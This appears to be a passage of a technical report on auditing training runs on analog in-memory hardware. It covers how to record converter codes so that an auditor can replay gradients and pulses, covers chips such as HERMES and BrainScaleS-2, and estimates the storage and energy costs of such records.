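| Pulses, second row | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Left in the buffer, second row | 0.0075, 0.00875 | 0.005, 0.0025 |

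In both cases, the two weights in the first row get 3 and 1 downward pulses. In the second row, the first weight gets 2 pulses rather than 3. The second weight gets one pulse either way, but the remainders differ. If the next update to that weight is 0.002, the noise-free buffer reaches 0.01075 and triggers a pulse, while the actual buffer holds only 0.0045 and does not.

The auditor receives the input, the target, the settings and the codes 3 and 6, but not W. The auditor multiplies the codes by 0.125 to get the outputs, subtracts the target to get the errors, and then computes the remaining rows of the table. For the first weight in the second row of W, the replay gives 2 pulses and a remainder of 0.005. If the trainer's checkpoint shows 3 pulses or a remainder of 0.0075, the digital work or the record contains an error.

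An auditor who repeated the multiplication instead would probably read code 5, calculate 3 pulses and suspect an honest trainer. But if the converter returned 6 and the trainer recorded 5 and fired 3 pulses to match, the trainer would still pass the replay.

After the update, the nominal value of that first weight is 0.27, but its real value is uncertain. In the memory model that Wu and colleagues use, pulse size varies from one pulse to the next with a standard deviation of 30%, so two pulses add roughly 0.02 ± 0.004, not counting differences between devices or the dependence on the cell's present state. The replay does not need the real value, because its effect on the next forward product will be included in the next codes.

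If another layer were below this one, the machine would also send the errors (0.375, −0.25) backward through the crossbar, and the record would need two more codes for this step.

### Where on the chip to record

In the example, a single multiplication turns the code into the output, but real chips need more steps. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes all of these steps for IBM's HERMES chip. HERMES runs networks that have already been trained, but a training chip would also have to turn raw readings into usable numbers.

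The chip has 64 cores, each with a crossbar of 256 × 256 cells, and holds about 4.2 million weights. At its fastest, it performs 63.1 trillion operations per second and 9.76 trillion per joule. A more precise reading mode, which Le Gallo and colleagues used for all accuracy tests, reaches about a quarter of that speed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the chip classified 92.81% correctly, compared with 93.67% for the same network in software.

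Every core has 256 ADCs, one for each output of the crossbar. In each ADC the current drives an oscillator, and counters count its cycles. A reading consists of two 12-bit integers, one for the positive and one for the negative current. A digital unit beside the crossbar then processes them as follows:

1. It converts the integers to 16-bit floating-point numbers.
2. It corrects the gain and offset of the individual ADC.
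3. It scales the result and, if the network requires it, sets negative values to zero.
4. It adds an 8-bit partial result from a neighbouring core, if the layer is spread over several cores.
5. It may again set negative values to zero, and then rounds the result to 8 bits.

Recording directly after the ADC takes 24 bits per reading and lets the replay check all five steps. Recording the final result takes 8 bits, but the auditor then has to trust all five steps. The difference in size is larger for layers that do not fit on one core. One layer of the image network has 2,016 inputs and is spread over eight cores, each of which calculates part of every output. By a simple count, the raw codes for one output take 8 × 24 = 192 bits, and the final result takes 8.

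Recording values late leaves earlier steps unchecked, and a cheat or fault in those steps could do serious damage. For example, a wrong gain setting for one ADC would make every result from that row of the chip wrong by the same factor. An auditor who knew the agreed setting could detect this by replaying from the raw codes. A replay from the 8-bit results would use the wrong values and show no mismatch.

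Training also limits how late the recording can be. The models of Wu and colleagues contain GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, and the backward pass uses its slope at the original input. GELU falls slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs and returns towards zero for very negative ones, so two different inputs can have the same output. The output alone therefore does not always determine the slope, and the recording must come before GELU. More generally, it must come no later than the first point where any digital calculation uses a value that cannot be recovered from later results.

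Recording early is difficult on HERMES because the links between cores carry 8-bit values, and the raw codes travel only on a bus inside each core. Recording the raw codes at full speed would probably require additional wiring or a hashing circuit inside the core. This extra hardware seems worthwhile where a designer can still choose to add it. The multiplication is already unchecked, and recording early means the auditor has to trust only the converter's output.

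### Calibration settings

HERMES corrects its ADCs before and after conversion, but a replay needs only the corrections made after. Before conversion, adjustable circuits compensate for differences in voltage and gain between the ADCs. The code already includes their effect, so the replay can ignore them. After conversion, the digital unit applies a gain and offset to each reading, and the auditor needs their exact values in the same 16-bit format the unit uses. The circuit settings still matter for judging whether the codes are plausible, because they affect the code that a given current produces.

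Le Gallo and colleagues calibrate the ADCs once rather than for each network, but a training run may last long enough to need recalibration. A machine can also multiply all of a core's results by a correction factor to compensate for the drift of phase-change cells. The record must contain each new factor and the step from which it applied. If the machine derives the factor from test readings, recording those readings lets the auditor check that calculation too. If the machine derives the factor from elapsed time, the replay needs the clock reading.

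The record must also specify the reading mode, because the codes are ambiguous without it. HERMES applies positive and negative inputs together in its fast mode, but in four separate operations in its precise mode.

### Repeated reads after saturation

When a current exceeds the ADC's range, the true size of the result is lost. Wu and colleagues handle this with *bound management*. If any output of a product is at the limit, the machine repeatedly halves the input and reads again until none is. It then doubles the result once for each halving.

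A replay therefore requires the number of times the machine halved the input. The trainer can record only this number and the last reading, but the auditor must then trust the number. Alternatively, the trainer can record every reading, including the saturated ones, which lets the auditor check that the machine repeated a read if and only if a code was at the limit.

The second method needs more storage, though perhaps not much more. Wu and colleagues chose the ADC range to make repetitions rare, and when they reran the forward products of a small trained model without random noise, no repetition occurred. The second method also gives a dishonest trainer less freedom. Each reading has fresh noise, so a trainer who can discard readings without recording them can take several and keep the most favorable one.

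### Writing loops

Wu and colleagues write weights open-loop, whereas some machines read a weight after each pulse and correct it. HERMES writes its weights this way before it runs a network. The controller first puts the cell into a known state, then applies a pulse, reads the conductance through the ADC, and adjusts the next pulse in proportion to the remaining error. It stops when the reading is within 5 counts of the target or after 30 attempts. In the more accurate of two writing methods, the controller also uses a reading to choose which of two devices in the cell to adjust.

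In such a loop, the number and strength of the pulses depend on noisy readings. To recompute the pulses, an auditor needs every reading, which could total 30 codes per weight for each write. A machine that ran this loop at every training step would produce a very different record from one with open-loop writing. Wu and colleagues avoid the loop because the extra reads and pulses take time and energy.

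The last reading in closed-loop writing would give the auditor a measurement of the new weight, while open-loop writing leaves only a count of pulses. The measurement is noisy and comes from the trainer's own converter, but it could help show whether the weights in the array are close to those the pulses should have produced.

An auditor could also accept a smaller record of only the final reading and the number of attempts. The auditor could then use the replay to confirm that the loop ended within the agreed margin, but not to check the individual pulses.

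### Random numbers, message order and sums

Training uses random numbers to shuffle data, set the starting weights and apply *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen values. If the numbers are generated from a seed, the machine needs to record only the seed and the generator's position. If a chip instead takes random bits from physical noise, for example to round pulse counts, the machine must record the bits themselves, as it does with converter codes.

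Messages between chips can arrive in a different order on each run. This is harmless if the receiver waits for all of them and processes them in a fixed order. If it processes them as they arrive, their order is an input to the computation and must be recorded.

How much the order of adding partial results matters depends on their number format. The raw codes are integers, and their sum is the same in any order unless it overflows. HERMES, however, adds the results after converting them to floating point, and rounds to 8 bits each time a core passes its result on. Adding the cores' results in a different order could change the final number, so the auditor must know how the layer was spread over the chip.

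The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the number of physical pulses. Suppose that the buffer receives three contributions, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that one pulse is worth 0.1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly above 0.6, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) slightly below it. Dividing by 0.1 and dropping the fraction gives 6 pulses in the first case and 5 in the second. Such discrepancies are rare for any one weight, but a large model has many millions of weights and goes through thousands of updates.

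The weight gradient is especially sensitive to rounding errors. It sums contributions from all tokens in a batch, and Wu and colleagues found that the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. In their example, 10.0 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, so a rounding error that is small relative to 10 can be large relative to the result. This is their main reason for computing the gradient digitally. It is also a reason for an auditor to require a fixed summation order, because honest computations that add the contributions in different orders can produce noticeably different gradients, and the gradient determines the pulses.

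Memory-saving techniques can add readings to the record. Many training programs discard the results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing gives the same numbers on a digital machine with fixed arithmetic, but on an analog machine it produces new readings with new noise, so the record must include both sets.

### How hard exact agreement is in practice

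The codes make the analog part reproducible, but the digital part must still match in every bit. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging tool of the same name, which ByteDance uses on digital training jobs with up to 512 accelerators. The tool compares two runs that should perform the same computation and finds the first operation whose results differ in any bit.

The engineers first remove the harmless causes of variation so that the comparison is meaningful. They fix the random seeds, the order of the data and the path along which accelerators combine their sums. They select deterministic versions of the basic operations and switch off the automatic search for the fastest version, because its result can differ each time. One of the standard libraries also requires the same software version, processor type and number of computing units on the processor for repeatable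 results.

A replay that starts in the middle of a run needs the complete digital state at that point. Zhou and colleagues list the random number generators, the optimizer's state, the position in the data and the counters that control the learning rate. In one of their cases, which engineers had spent three days on, a resumed run differed at once from the original because a naming conflict had set the optimizer's step counter to zero. On an analog machine, the buffer H would also have to be recorded, since losing its remainders would change when the next pulses occur.

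In another case, which resembles the problem of message order, the loss depended on which type of machine ran the job because the communication software combined the sums using a different tree on each type. The calculation was mathematically the same but the bits differed. Engineers took three days to find the cause by hand, and about ten minutes with OpGuard.

Such cases show that settings can be fixed once somebody has found them, but genuine faults are harder. When a model was being trained on text and images with about a thousand processors, its loss began to differ from that of a correct run after more than 3,000 steps, at first by only 0.00001. Engineers searched for five days. The cause was seven-year-old code in PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, in which parallel threads occasionally overwrote each other's results.

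An honest trainer with that bug would fail an exact replay. Faulty hardware can cause the same failure. Zhou and colleagues also report 21 machines that silently produced wrong numbers after passing the manufacturer's health checks. A verification scheme therefore needs a procedure for handling such failures, and the trainer has a reason to test replays before the audited run begins.

Accepting small differences between values is a poor remedy for variation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls on variation and allowed differences of up to 0.00001, the tool found the exact faulty operation in only 10 of 20 cases, and in only 7 when they allowed differences of up to 0.001. With a small tolerance, the tool still mistook some harmless variation for faults, and with a larger one it missed real faults until they had spread.

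Even a strict comparison has to exclude memory that programs reserve but never fill with meaningful data, such as padding at the end of a table, because its contents can differ between correct runs. Engineers typically found two to ten such harmless differences when they first applied the tool to a new model or type of hardware. The trainer and the auditor would have to agree in advance which values to compare.

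Storing every intermediate result would have made training about 3,000 times slower, so the tool stores a 32-bit checksum of each operation's result for comparison. In the usual mode, this makes training 25 to 45% slower. The checksum combines all the bits of a result but ignores their order, so swapping two rows of a table doesn't change it. This is acceptable for finding accidental errors, but to catch a trainer who wants to deceive, the auditor needs a cryptographic hash, which takes more computation.

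An analog machine may have an easier task in one respect, because the circuits beside a HERMES core process values one after another in a fixed sequence, which leaves a scheduler little to vary. The difficulties that Zhou and colleagues describe would arise mainly in the weight gradient and the optimizer, if these run on general-purpose processors. In Wu and colleagues' design, the auditor also does most of its recomputation in these two steps.

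## How much of a run can be recomputed on different kinds of analog machine?

With a perfect converter record, an auditor can always recompute the digital steps of a run. The auditor can also recover the trained weights exactly if the machine keeps them in digital memory between steps. If the weights exist only as conductances, the auditor gets a list of the pulses that the machine fired to change them, but not the weights themselves.

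*Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, sorts training methods by whether the learning happens in a simulation, partly on a computer and partly on the device, or in the material itself. Training in a simulation is ordinary digital training, so an auditor needs no converter record to check it, even if an analog chip later runs the model. Once the device takes part in training, where the weights are stored matters more to an auditor. In *reservoir computing*, for example, the physical system stays fixed and a computer trains only a final layer that combines its outputs, so all the trained weights are digital, whatever the material is.

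### Weights kept as digital numbers

In *physics-aware training*, a physical system performs the forward pass and a computer does the rest. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, demonstrated it with a vibrating metal plate, a transistor circuit and laser light. Each layer is a physical process with adjustable settings θ. The computer sends the input x and the settings to the apparatus and measures the output y. After the last layer, it compares the result with the correct answer and works backwards to find out how the settings should change. Nobody can differentiate a metal plate, so for this step the computer uses a digital model f_m that approximates the physical process:

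g_θ = (∂f_m/∂θ)ᵀ g_y

Here g_y is the error signal at the layer's output and g_θ is the gradient for its settings. The computer evaluates the derivative at the actual input and settings.

The optical network passes light five times through a crystal that doubles its frequency. It has about 250 physical and 10 digital parameters, and it recognised 93% of spoken vowels correctly. Between passes, the computer rescales the measured spectrum and turns it into the next input. Only these spectra come from outside the computer. An auditor who has them, the starting settings, the training data and the digital model can recompute every later value of θ. The digital model must also be recorded because even a slightly different model would give different gradients.

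The trained network's behavior depends on the apparatus as well as the exact settings. Wright and colleagues trained the settings entirely within the digital model and then transferred them to the real optics, where the network reached only about 40% accuracy. The model was very accurate and included the noise, but small errors compounded from layer to layer. An auditor who runs the recovered settings in a simulator may therefore see a network that behaves rather differently from the trainer's.

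BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, imitates neurons that communicate by brief pulses called spikes. Each of its 512 neuron circuits has a voltage that rises and falls with incoming spikes. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit emits a spike and resets. The weights are 6-bit numbers. In *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) trained the chip "in the loop". The chip runs the network while its converters sample the voltages. An ordinary computer then calculates the weight updates from the voltages and spikes and writes the new weights to the chip. On reduced-size images of handwritten digits, the network reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 97.5% in software.

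This training method already produces a converter record. The converters sample 256 neurons every 1.7 microseconds, and the chip sends the samples to external memory at 1.2 gigabits per second. The trainer would only have to keep them, along with the time-stamped spikes. The computer also uses unmeasured quantities, such as the currents flowing into the neurons, but it estimates them from the spikes and weights with a fixed formula that the auditor can apply too. The voltages between samples are lost, but the replay does not need them because the weight updates never used them. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports the same kind of training, with the same recorded quantities, for handwritten digits and satellite images.

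Photonic chips can measure the gradient instead of calculating it. In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022), light travels through a mesh of programmable phase shifters, whose settings act as the weights. One pass carries the input forward, another carries the error signal backward, and in a third the two interfere. Interference makes the power in the third pass differ from the sum of the powers in the first two, and this difference gives the gradient at each phase shifter. The method therefore needs power readings at every phase shifter in all three passes. The network had only three layers and four ports, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025).

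A replay recovers the phase settings exactly if the record includes all the power readings. But it checks less than a replay of physics-aware training, because the auditor takes the gradient itself from the recorded converter outputs. A false reading at one phase shifter directly changes that shifter's setting, and the auditor has no digital calculation that would expose the error.

Newer photonic hardware is still tiny. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025) describes a network of four input and four output neurons that learned to tell apart the letters S, J, T and U. The network's weight updates go through an external control loop, where a trainer could record them.

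### Commanded weights and actual conductances

Machines that compute gradients digitally but store weights as conductances are harder to audit. Wu and colleagues only simulated such a machine, but Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, had already used one with real phase-change memory to train a two-layer network. Each of the network's 198,760 weights was the difference between two conductances, so it needed 397,520 devices. As in the simulated design, a digital buffer accumulated small updates. After 30 passes through 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the network classified 97.73% of test images correctly.

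From a record of such a run, an auditor can recompute the gradients, the accumulated updates and every pulse. Adding the nominal effect of all the pulses to the starting weight gives the *commanded weight*. Pulses of uneven size are one reason why the actual weight differs from it. There are others:

- The starting value is itself a measurement. Nandakumar and colleagues began with conductances scattered around 1.6 microsiemens, with a standard deviation of 0.83, and read them from the hardware.
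- In phase-change memory, repeated pulses have less and less effect as the conductance approaches its maximum.
- The conductance drifts after each pulse, and every new pulse restarts the drift.

Random variation between pulses partly averages out, but a consistent imbalance does not. Suppose a weight receives 500 upward and 500 downward pulses, so its commanded value stays the same and the replay shows no change. If pulse sizes vary independently with a standard deviation of 30%, as in the memory model of Wu and colleagues, the random error is about 0.3 × √1000, or 9.5 pulses. If downward pulses are also 10% stronger than upward ones, the weight ends up 50 pulses too low. The imbalance usually depends on the conductance, so a real weight tends to move towards the point where upward and downward pulses have equal effect.

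The newest hardware of this type also varies widely from device to device. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) used up to 8,064 memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the voltages applied earlier, to recognise four species of bear from features that a digital network had extracted. When a gradient exceeds a threshold, the machine applies a single weak pulse, regardless of the gradient's size, to lower one of the two conductances that represent the weight. A two-layer network trained with ordinary backpropagation reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 93.8% in software.

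Renaudineau and colleagues measured how 1,268 of these devices responded to thousands of pulses. In most of them, conductance fell almost in proportion to the number of pulses. In some, conductance and pulse count were nearly uncorrelated, and in a few, conductance tended to rise. Even a perfect list of pulses predicts the weights in such devices poorly. A simulation that played back the measured responses reproduced the team's learning curves, so statistical predictions work well, but they describe a typical run, not the conductances that a particular run reached.

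### Reading the array through its converters

A trainer can narrow this gap by measuring the weights and adding the measurements to the record. As *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems* describes, the machine applies a voltage too small to change the cell, an amplifier turns the resulting current into a voltage, and an ADC digitises it. This gives an estimate of the cell's conductance without needing the history of pulses.

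Both teams that trained on real devices relied heavily on such readings, because they did the matrix products of their two-layer networks in software. Renaudineau and colleagues read every device before and after each update. Nandakumar and colleagues re-read the second layer, the changed devices and 785 pairs from the first layer after each image that caused an update. An auditor could use these readings to recompute even the matrix products. The commercial case for analog hardware requires doing the multiplications in the array, and on a machine that does so there would be no reason to read single weights so often.

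The accuracy of the estimate depends on the noise and on how the machine represents weights. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico et al., 2025) cites read noise of 0.2 to 2% of the conductance for its type of resistive memory. Suppose a weight is stored as the difference between two conductances, 50 and 45 microsiemens, and each reading has an error of 1%. The error of the difference is then about 0.7 microsiemens, or 13% of the weight. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 readings reduces this to 1.3%. Averaging helps less in phase-change memory, because most of the noise fluctuates slowly and so affects successive readings in the same way. Averaging also cannot correct an error in the converter's gain.

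A conductance reading also becomes outdated as the device drifts. Renaudineau and colleagues stored 3,456 programmed devices, with conductances from 16 to 100 microsiemens, and found that 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens after 90 days. That is good stability for this technology, but nearly one device in ten had drifted further.

If the trainer reads out the array to publish a digital copy of the model, the auditor can recompute that copy exactly from the recorded codes. The network in the array remains slightly different from the copy, so an audit agreement would have to define which of them counts as "the trained model". If the trainer takes no dedicated readings, an auditor could still try to estimate the conductances from the inputs and outputs recorded during training.

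### Updates made inside the array

Computing a gradient digitally takes at least one multiplication per weight and example. In *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (2016), Gokmen and Vlasov proposed letting the array do this work. The machine sends a random train of pulses along each row, with more pulses for a larger input xᵢ, and another along each column, with more pulses for a larger error signal δⱼ. Each pulse has half the voltage that a cell needs to change, so a cell changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. If the trains have L time slots, the average number of coincidences is

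L · p(xᵢ) · p(δⱼ),

where p is the probability of a pulse in a slot. This is proportional to xᵢδⱼ, the entry of the gradient for that weight. All cells update at the same time, however large the array is.

For example, with 10 slots and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, a cell gets two coincidences on average, but about one time in nine it gets none. The forward and backward products pass through ADCs, so an auditor can compute x and δ from the recorded codes. If the pulse trains are generated from a seed, the auditor can also regenerate them and count the coincidences at every cell. Recording physically random trains would take 5,120 bits per update for a 256 × 256 array and 10 slots.

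In many devices the half-voltage pulses have a small effect, though ideally they would have none. Choi, Stecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that a half-voltage pulse had on average less than 0.5% of the effect of a full one in their devices. In their simulation of a network with 203,264 weights, an effect this small reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only from 90.6% to 89.1%. With a ratio of 20%, accuracy dropped to 48.8%. Because most pulses do not coincide, an auditor estimating conductances has to count the half-voltage pulses as well.

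With plain updates of this kind, no weight, accumulated update or optimizer state ever exists as a digital number. Apart from the data order and the random number generator, only the conductances carry anything from one step to the next. This weakens a replay, because the auditor can check that each step is consistent in itself, but not that one step's pulses led to the next step's readings. In Wu and colleagues' design, by contrast, the digital buffer links each step to the next, so removing a step from the record would produce a mismatch.

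Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory*, reported the first training with parallel updates of this general type. Their array had 3 × 3 cells and learned three logic functions. They used pulses of calculated length instead of random pulse trains, and a cell changed only while its row and column switches were both on. They measured the weights only for later analysis, not for training, and found that a simulation predicted the course of individual weights almost perfectly. With devices this regular, commanded and actual weights can stay close, at least over a short training run on nine cells.

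Larger arrays are appearing. Noh, Kwak and colleagues fabricated electrochemical arrays of about 4,000 cells and characterised an 8 × 8 array (*Retention-aware zero-shifting technique for Tiki-Taka algorithm-based analog deep learning accelerator*). In the newest result, from September 2026, Kwak and Kim presented a 64 × 64 array with built-in circuits for on-chip training (*Electrochemical RAM for Energy-Efficient Analog AI Accelerators*).

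The *Tiki-Taka* algorithm, which Gokmen and Haensch introduced in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, copes better with devices that respond unevenly to upward and downward pulses. It splits each weight matrix between two arrays, W = γA + C, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. According to *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware*, the machine repeats the following cycle:

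1. It uses both arrays for the forward and backward products.
2. It applies the parallel update only to A, and does this for a fixed number of steps.
3. It feeds a simple test vector u into A, for example one with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and reads the result v.
4. It sets the entries of v that are smaller than the noise to zero, and uses u and the rest of v for a parallel update of C.

The readings v are converter outputs and belong in the record. They give the auditor a noisy reading of one column of A at a time. C holds the part of the weights that builds up over the run, but the algorithm never reads C on its own. If γ is 1, the hardware can add the currents of both arrays before conversion, so the codes from the forward and backward products contain only the sum. Falcone and colleagues mention a hardware demonstration of the second version of Tiki-Taka on small tasks. They evaluated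 a later version themselves, but only in simulations based on measurements of an 8 × 4 array.

### No converter between the layers

Some designs pass analog signals directly from one layer to the next and digitise only the final output. This saves energy and time but leaves an auditor with little to recompute.

Guo, Aadhi and colleagues (2025), in *Fully analog end-to-end online training*, envisage such a machine. Each neuron's output would modulate the light that enters the next layer, and the modulator would also provide the nonlinear function. To train, the machine nudges all the weights up or down at random, measures how the loss changes, and moves each weight in the direction that seemed to help. Suppose the loss falls from 0.40 to 0.38 when the first weight goes up by 0.01 and the second goes down by 0.01. The estimated gradients are then −2 and +2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the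 first weight rises by 0.02 and the second falls by 0.02.

The experiment had a single layer with two inputs and two weights, and it classified points on a plane with over 90% accuracy when a straight line separated the classes. Despite the title, it depended on digital equipment. A programmable digital chip with converters supplied the inputs, measured the output and controlled the voltage sources that set the weights. An auditor with the output readings and the random signs could therefore recompute every voltage. But the weight that a voltage produces also depends on temperature and on heat from neighbouring components, which the system adapts to without measuring.

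A deeper network would not need more readings per trial. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) presents a design with 1,796 adjustable parameters and no electronic conversion between layers. The parameters are first trained conventionally on a computer, then fine-tuned with small random changes, using 16 forward passes per step regardless of the number of parameters. The chip has so far only been simulated, and in simulation it classified 94.49% of handwritten digits correctly.

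In both designs, the auditor can recompute the weight settings because a digital controller calculates them. The signals between the layers are never digitized, so there are no intermediate results to check, and the entire update depends on a few loss readings that the auditor must accept. If the weight updates were analog too, the auditor could not recompute the settings either. General-purpose analog computers, as Ulmann and colleagues describe them, run continuously, and an operator can pause them to read out values. A record of training on such a machine would contain the values at each pause, but the auditor could not recompute what happened between pauses.

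### What a perfect record recovers

| Design | Values recorded | Values recovered | Values left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital weights, calculated gradients (physics-aware training, BrainScaleS-2) | Output of each physical layer, or voltages and spikes | Gradients and weights at every step | How the device responds to these weights |
| Digital weights, measured gradients (photonic mesh) | Outputs and light power at every phase shifter | Phase settings at every step | Whether the measured gradients were right; response of the device |
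| Digital gradients, weights as conductances | Codes of forward and backward products, and any readings of weights | Gradients, accumulated updates, pulses and any published digital copy | Actual conductances, except for noisy readings |
| Parallel updates inside the array | Codes of forward and backward products; seed or pulse trains; for Tiki-Taka, readings of A | Layer inputs, error signals and pulses at every cell | Actual conductances; whether one step led to the next |
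| No converter between layers, digital controller | Final outputs or losses; seed for the random nudges | Weight settings | All signals between layers; response of the device |
| No converter between layers, analog updates | Final outputs and values read during pauses | Digital processing of those readings | Weights between pauses and all signals between layers |

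## How large is the record, and how far can it be shrunk?

On a machine that computes gradients digitally and stores weights as conductances, converter codes from the forward and backward products make up nearly all of the record. Their number depends on the size of the arrays. An array with N inputs performs N multiplications and N additions for each output, and a converter turns that output into one code. The machine therefore produces one code per 2N analog operations, so codes of b bits cost

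b / (2N) bits per analog operation.

For 9-bit codes and 256 inputs, this is about 0.018 bits. The sizes, prices and energies that follow are illustrative calculations unless a source is named.

### The data rate of one chip

The arrays of IBM's HERMES chip have 256 inputs, so each output code takes 512 operations (256 multiplications and 256 additions). At its peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second, the chip produces about 123 billion codes per second. Le Gallo and colleagues measured that 64 cores with 256 outputs each finish a product in 133 nanoseconds, which gives the same rate. This comes to 123 GB per second at 8 bits per code, or about 370 GB per second for the raw 24-bit readings.

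The chip can't sustain this rate when it runs a network. The digital unit in each core processes one reading per clock cycle, at up to 400 million cycles per second, so the 64 units together handle at most 25.6 billion readings, or 77 GB of raw codes, per second. The links between cores are a tighter limit. Each carries 3.2 gigabits per second, just enough for 8-bit results at the digital unit's full speed. Raw codes would need three times that capacity, or 14 times at the array's peak speed. A training chip would need faster digital circuits to make good use of its arrays, so the peak rate is the safer basis for designing a recorder.

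The estimates here assume round figures for data-centre hardware in 2026: a flash drive that holds 30 TB, writes 10 GB per second, draws 20 watts and costs $200 per terabyte, and hard disks that cost $20 per terabyte. The results scale in proportion. Recording raw codes at the peak rate would require 37 flash drives and fill them in 50 minutes. The drives would draw 740 watts to record a chip whose arrays and converters use about 6.5 watts.

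### A small language model

The 12-block, 124-million-parameter model of Wu and colleagues has a width of 768, meaning that it represents each token by 768 numbers. The training run processed 2.47 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The analog products in each block give the following number of codes per token.

| Product | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values (the inputs to attention) | 2,304 | 768 |
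| Attention output | 768 | 768 |
| First feed-forward layer | 3,072 | 768 |
| Second feed-forward layer | 768 | 3,072 |
| Total | 6,912 | 5,376 |

The 12 blocks produce 147,456 codes per token, or 410 TB over the whole run at 9 bits per code. This assumes queries, keys and values share one array, as in Wu and colleagues' model. With three separate arrays, the backward pass would read each one and add the results digitally, so the blocks would produce about 166,000 codes per token, or 460 TB.

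The output layer produces many codes because it scores all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Together, the output layer, its backward product and the analog lookup of each input token add 51,793 codes per token, which brings the total to about 199,000 codes per token, or 554 TB for the run. The rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues is similar in size, with 92 million entries for a 512-token step of a comparable model, compared with 102 million codes here for the same number of tokens.

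Repeated reads after saturation would add to the size of the record. They are most likely in the output layer, whose results include unusually large values. One extra read of that layer for every token would make the record a quarter larger.

These figures also assume that arrays can be any size, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation. If the arrays have only 256 inputs, the machine must split each product into parts, convert each part separately and add the results digitally. Recording every partial sum takes about 966,000 codes per token and 2.7 petabytes (2,700 TB) in total, almost five times as much as without splitting. The size rule gives nearly the same count. The forward and backward passes take four operations per weight for each token, or 494 million in all, and dividing by 512 gives 965,000 codes.

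Storing the 554 TB on hard disks would cost about $11,000. The equivalent digital training takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations by Wu and colleagues' measure. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish it in an hour and a half, which costs $3 at an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

### A run of 10²⁵ operations

As layers get wider, the record grows more slowly than the computation because each output takes more operations. In a block of width d, the matrices contain about 12d² weights. Training takes about six operations per weight and token: two in the forward pass, two in the backward pass and two for the weight gradient. Each block therefore performs 72d² operations per token and produces 16d outputs over the two passes. This is 4.5d operations per output, regardless of the number of blocks in the model.

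For a width of 16,384 and 10²⁵ operations, this gives 1.36 × 10²⁰ outputs, excluding the vocabulary and the attention products. At 9 bits each, the record takes about 150 exabytes (150 million TB). Recording every partial sum from 256-input arrays takes about 15 zettabytes (15 billion TB), or 13 zettabytes at 8 bits. The larger record is nearly 100 times the size of the smaller one, compared with only five times for the small model.

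No one is likely to build a single array with 16,384 inputs. *On the accuracy of analog neural network inference accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) limits its arrays to 1,152 inputs because the voltage drops along the wires grow faster than the array. Even at that size, recording the partial sums would take more than 3 zettabytes, so the practical choice is to add them digitally and record only the totals.

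But an exact total needs more than 9 bits. Adding 64 codes of 9 bits can give a 15-bit number, and the products with the most inputs need 17 bits. The average is about 15.4 bits, which makes the record 260 exabytes. The auditor must also trust the adders.

If the run lasts 100 days, writing 150 exabytes takes about 18 TB per second, which 1,800 of the assumed flash drives could handle. Capacity is the harder problem, because holding the data takes five million such drives. Storing it on hard disks instead would cost about $3 billion. Under the earlier assumptions, the same run on digital processors would cost about $14 million, so storage would cost over 200 times as much as the computation. For the small model, the ratio was several thousand. The trainer could reuse the disks if the auditor allowed it to delete old codes, but 150 exabytes still looks too expensive to archive routinely.

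### Energy

HERMES uses about 52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to produce one output in its fast mode and 206 in its precise mode, counting the array, the input circuits and the converters. For recording, this estimate assumes 5 picojoules per bit to move data off the chip and 1 to hash it in a dedicated circuit. The assumed flash drive uses 250 picojoules per bit (20 watts divided by 80 gigabits per second).

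| Step | 8-bit code | Raw 24-bit reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moving it off the chip | 40 pJ | 120 pJ |
| Hashing it | 8 pJ | 24 pJ |
| Writing it to flash | 2,000 pJ | 6,000 pJ |

Hashing the data takes little energy, and moving it takes about as much as the analog product itself. Writing it to storage takes far more than either. In the fast mode, storing each raw reading takes over 100 times the energy of producing it, which would cancel the tens- to hundreds-fold gain that makes analog training attractive.

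The comparison is less extreme for a real workload with its digital steps included. Le Gallo and colleagues measured 1.51 microjoules per product in the precise mode for an image-network layer with 224 outputs, spread over eight cores. Writing the 1,792 raw readings to flash would take 10.8 microjoules, seven times as much. Writing only the 224 final results, at 8 bits each, would add 30% to the measured energy.

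For the run of 10²⁵ operations, computing the analog products would take about 750 megawatt-hours at the efficiency of HERMES's precise mode. Writing 150 exabytes to flash would add about 85 megawatt-hours, but writing all the partial sums would add 8,100. At an assumed 8 watts and 250 MB per second, a hard disk uses 16 times as much energy per bit as flash, so writing the 150 exabytes to disk would take more energy than computing the analog products.

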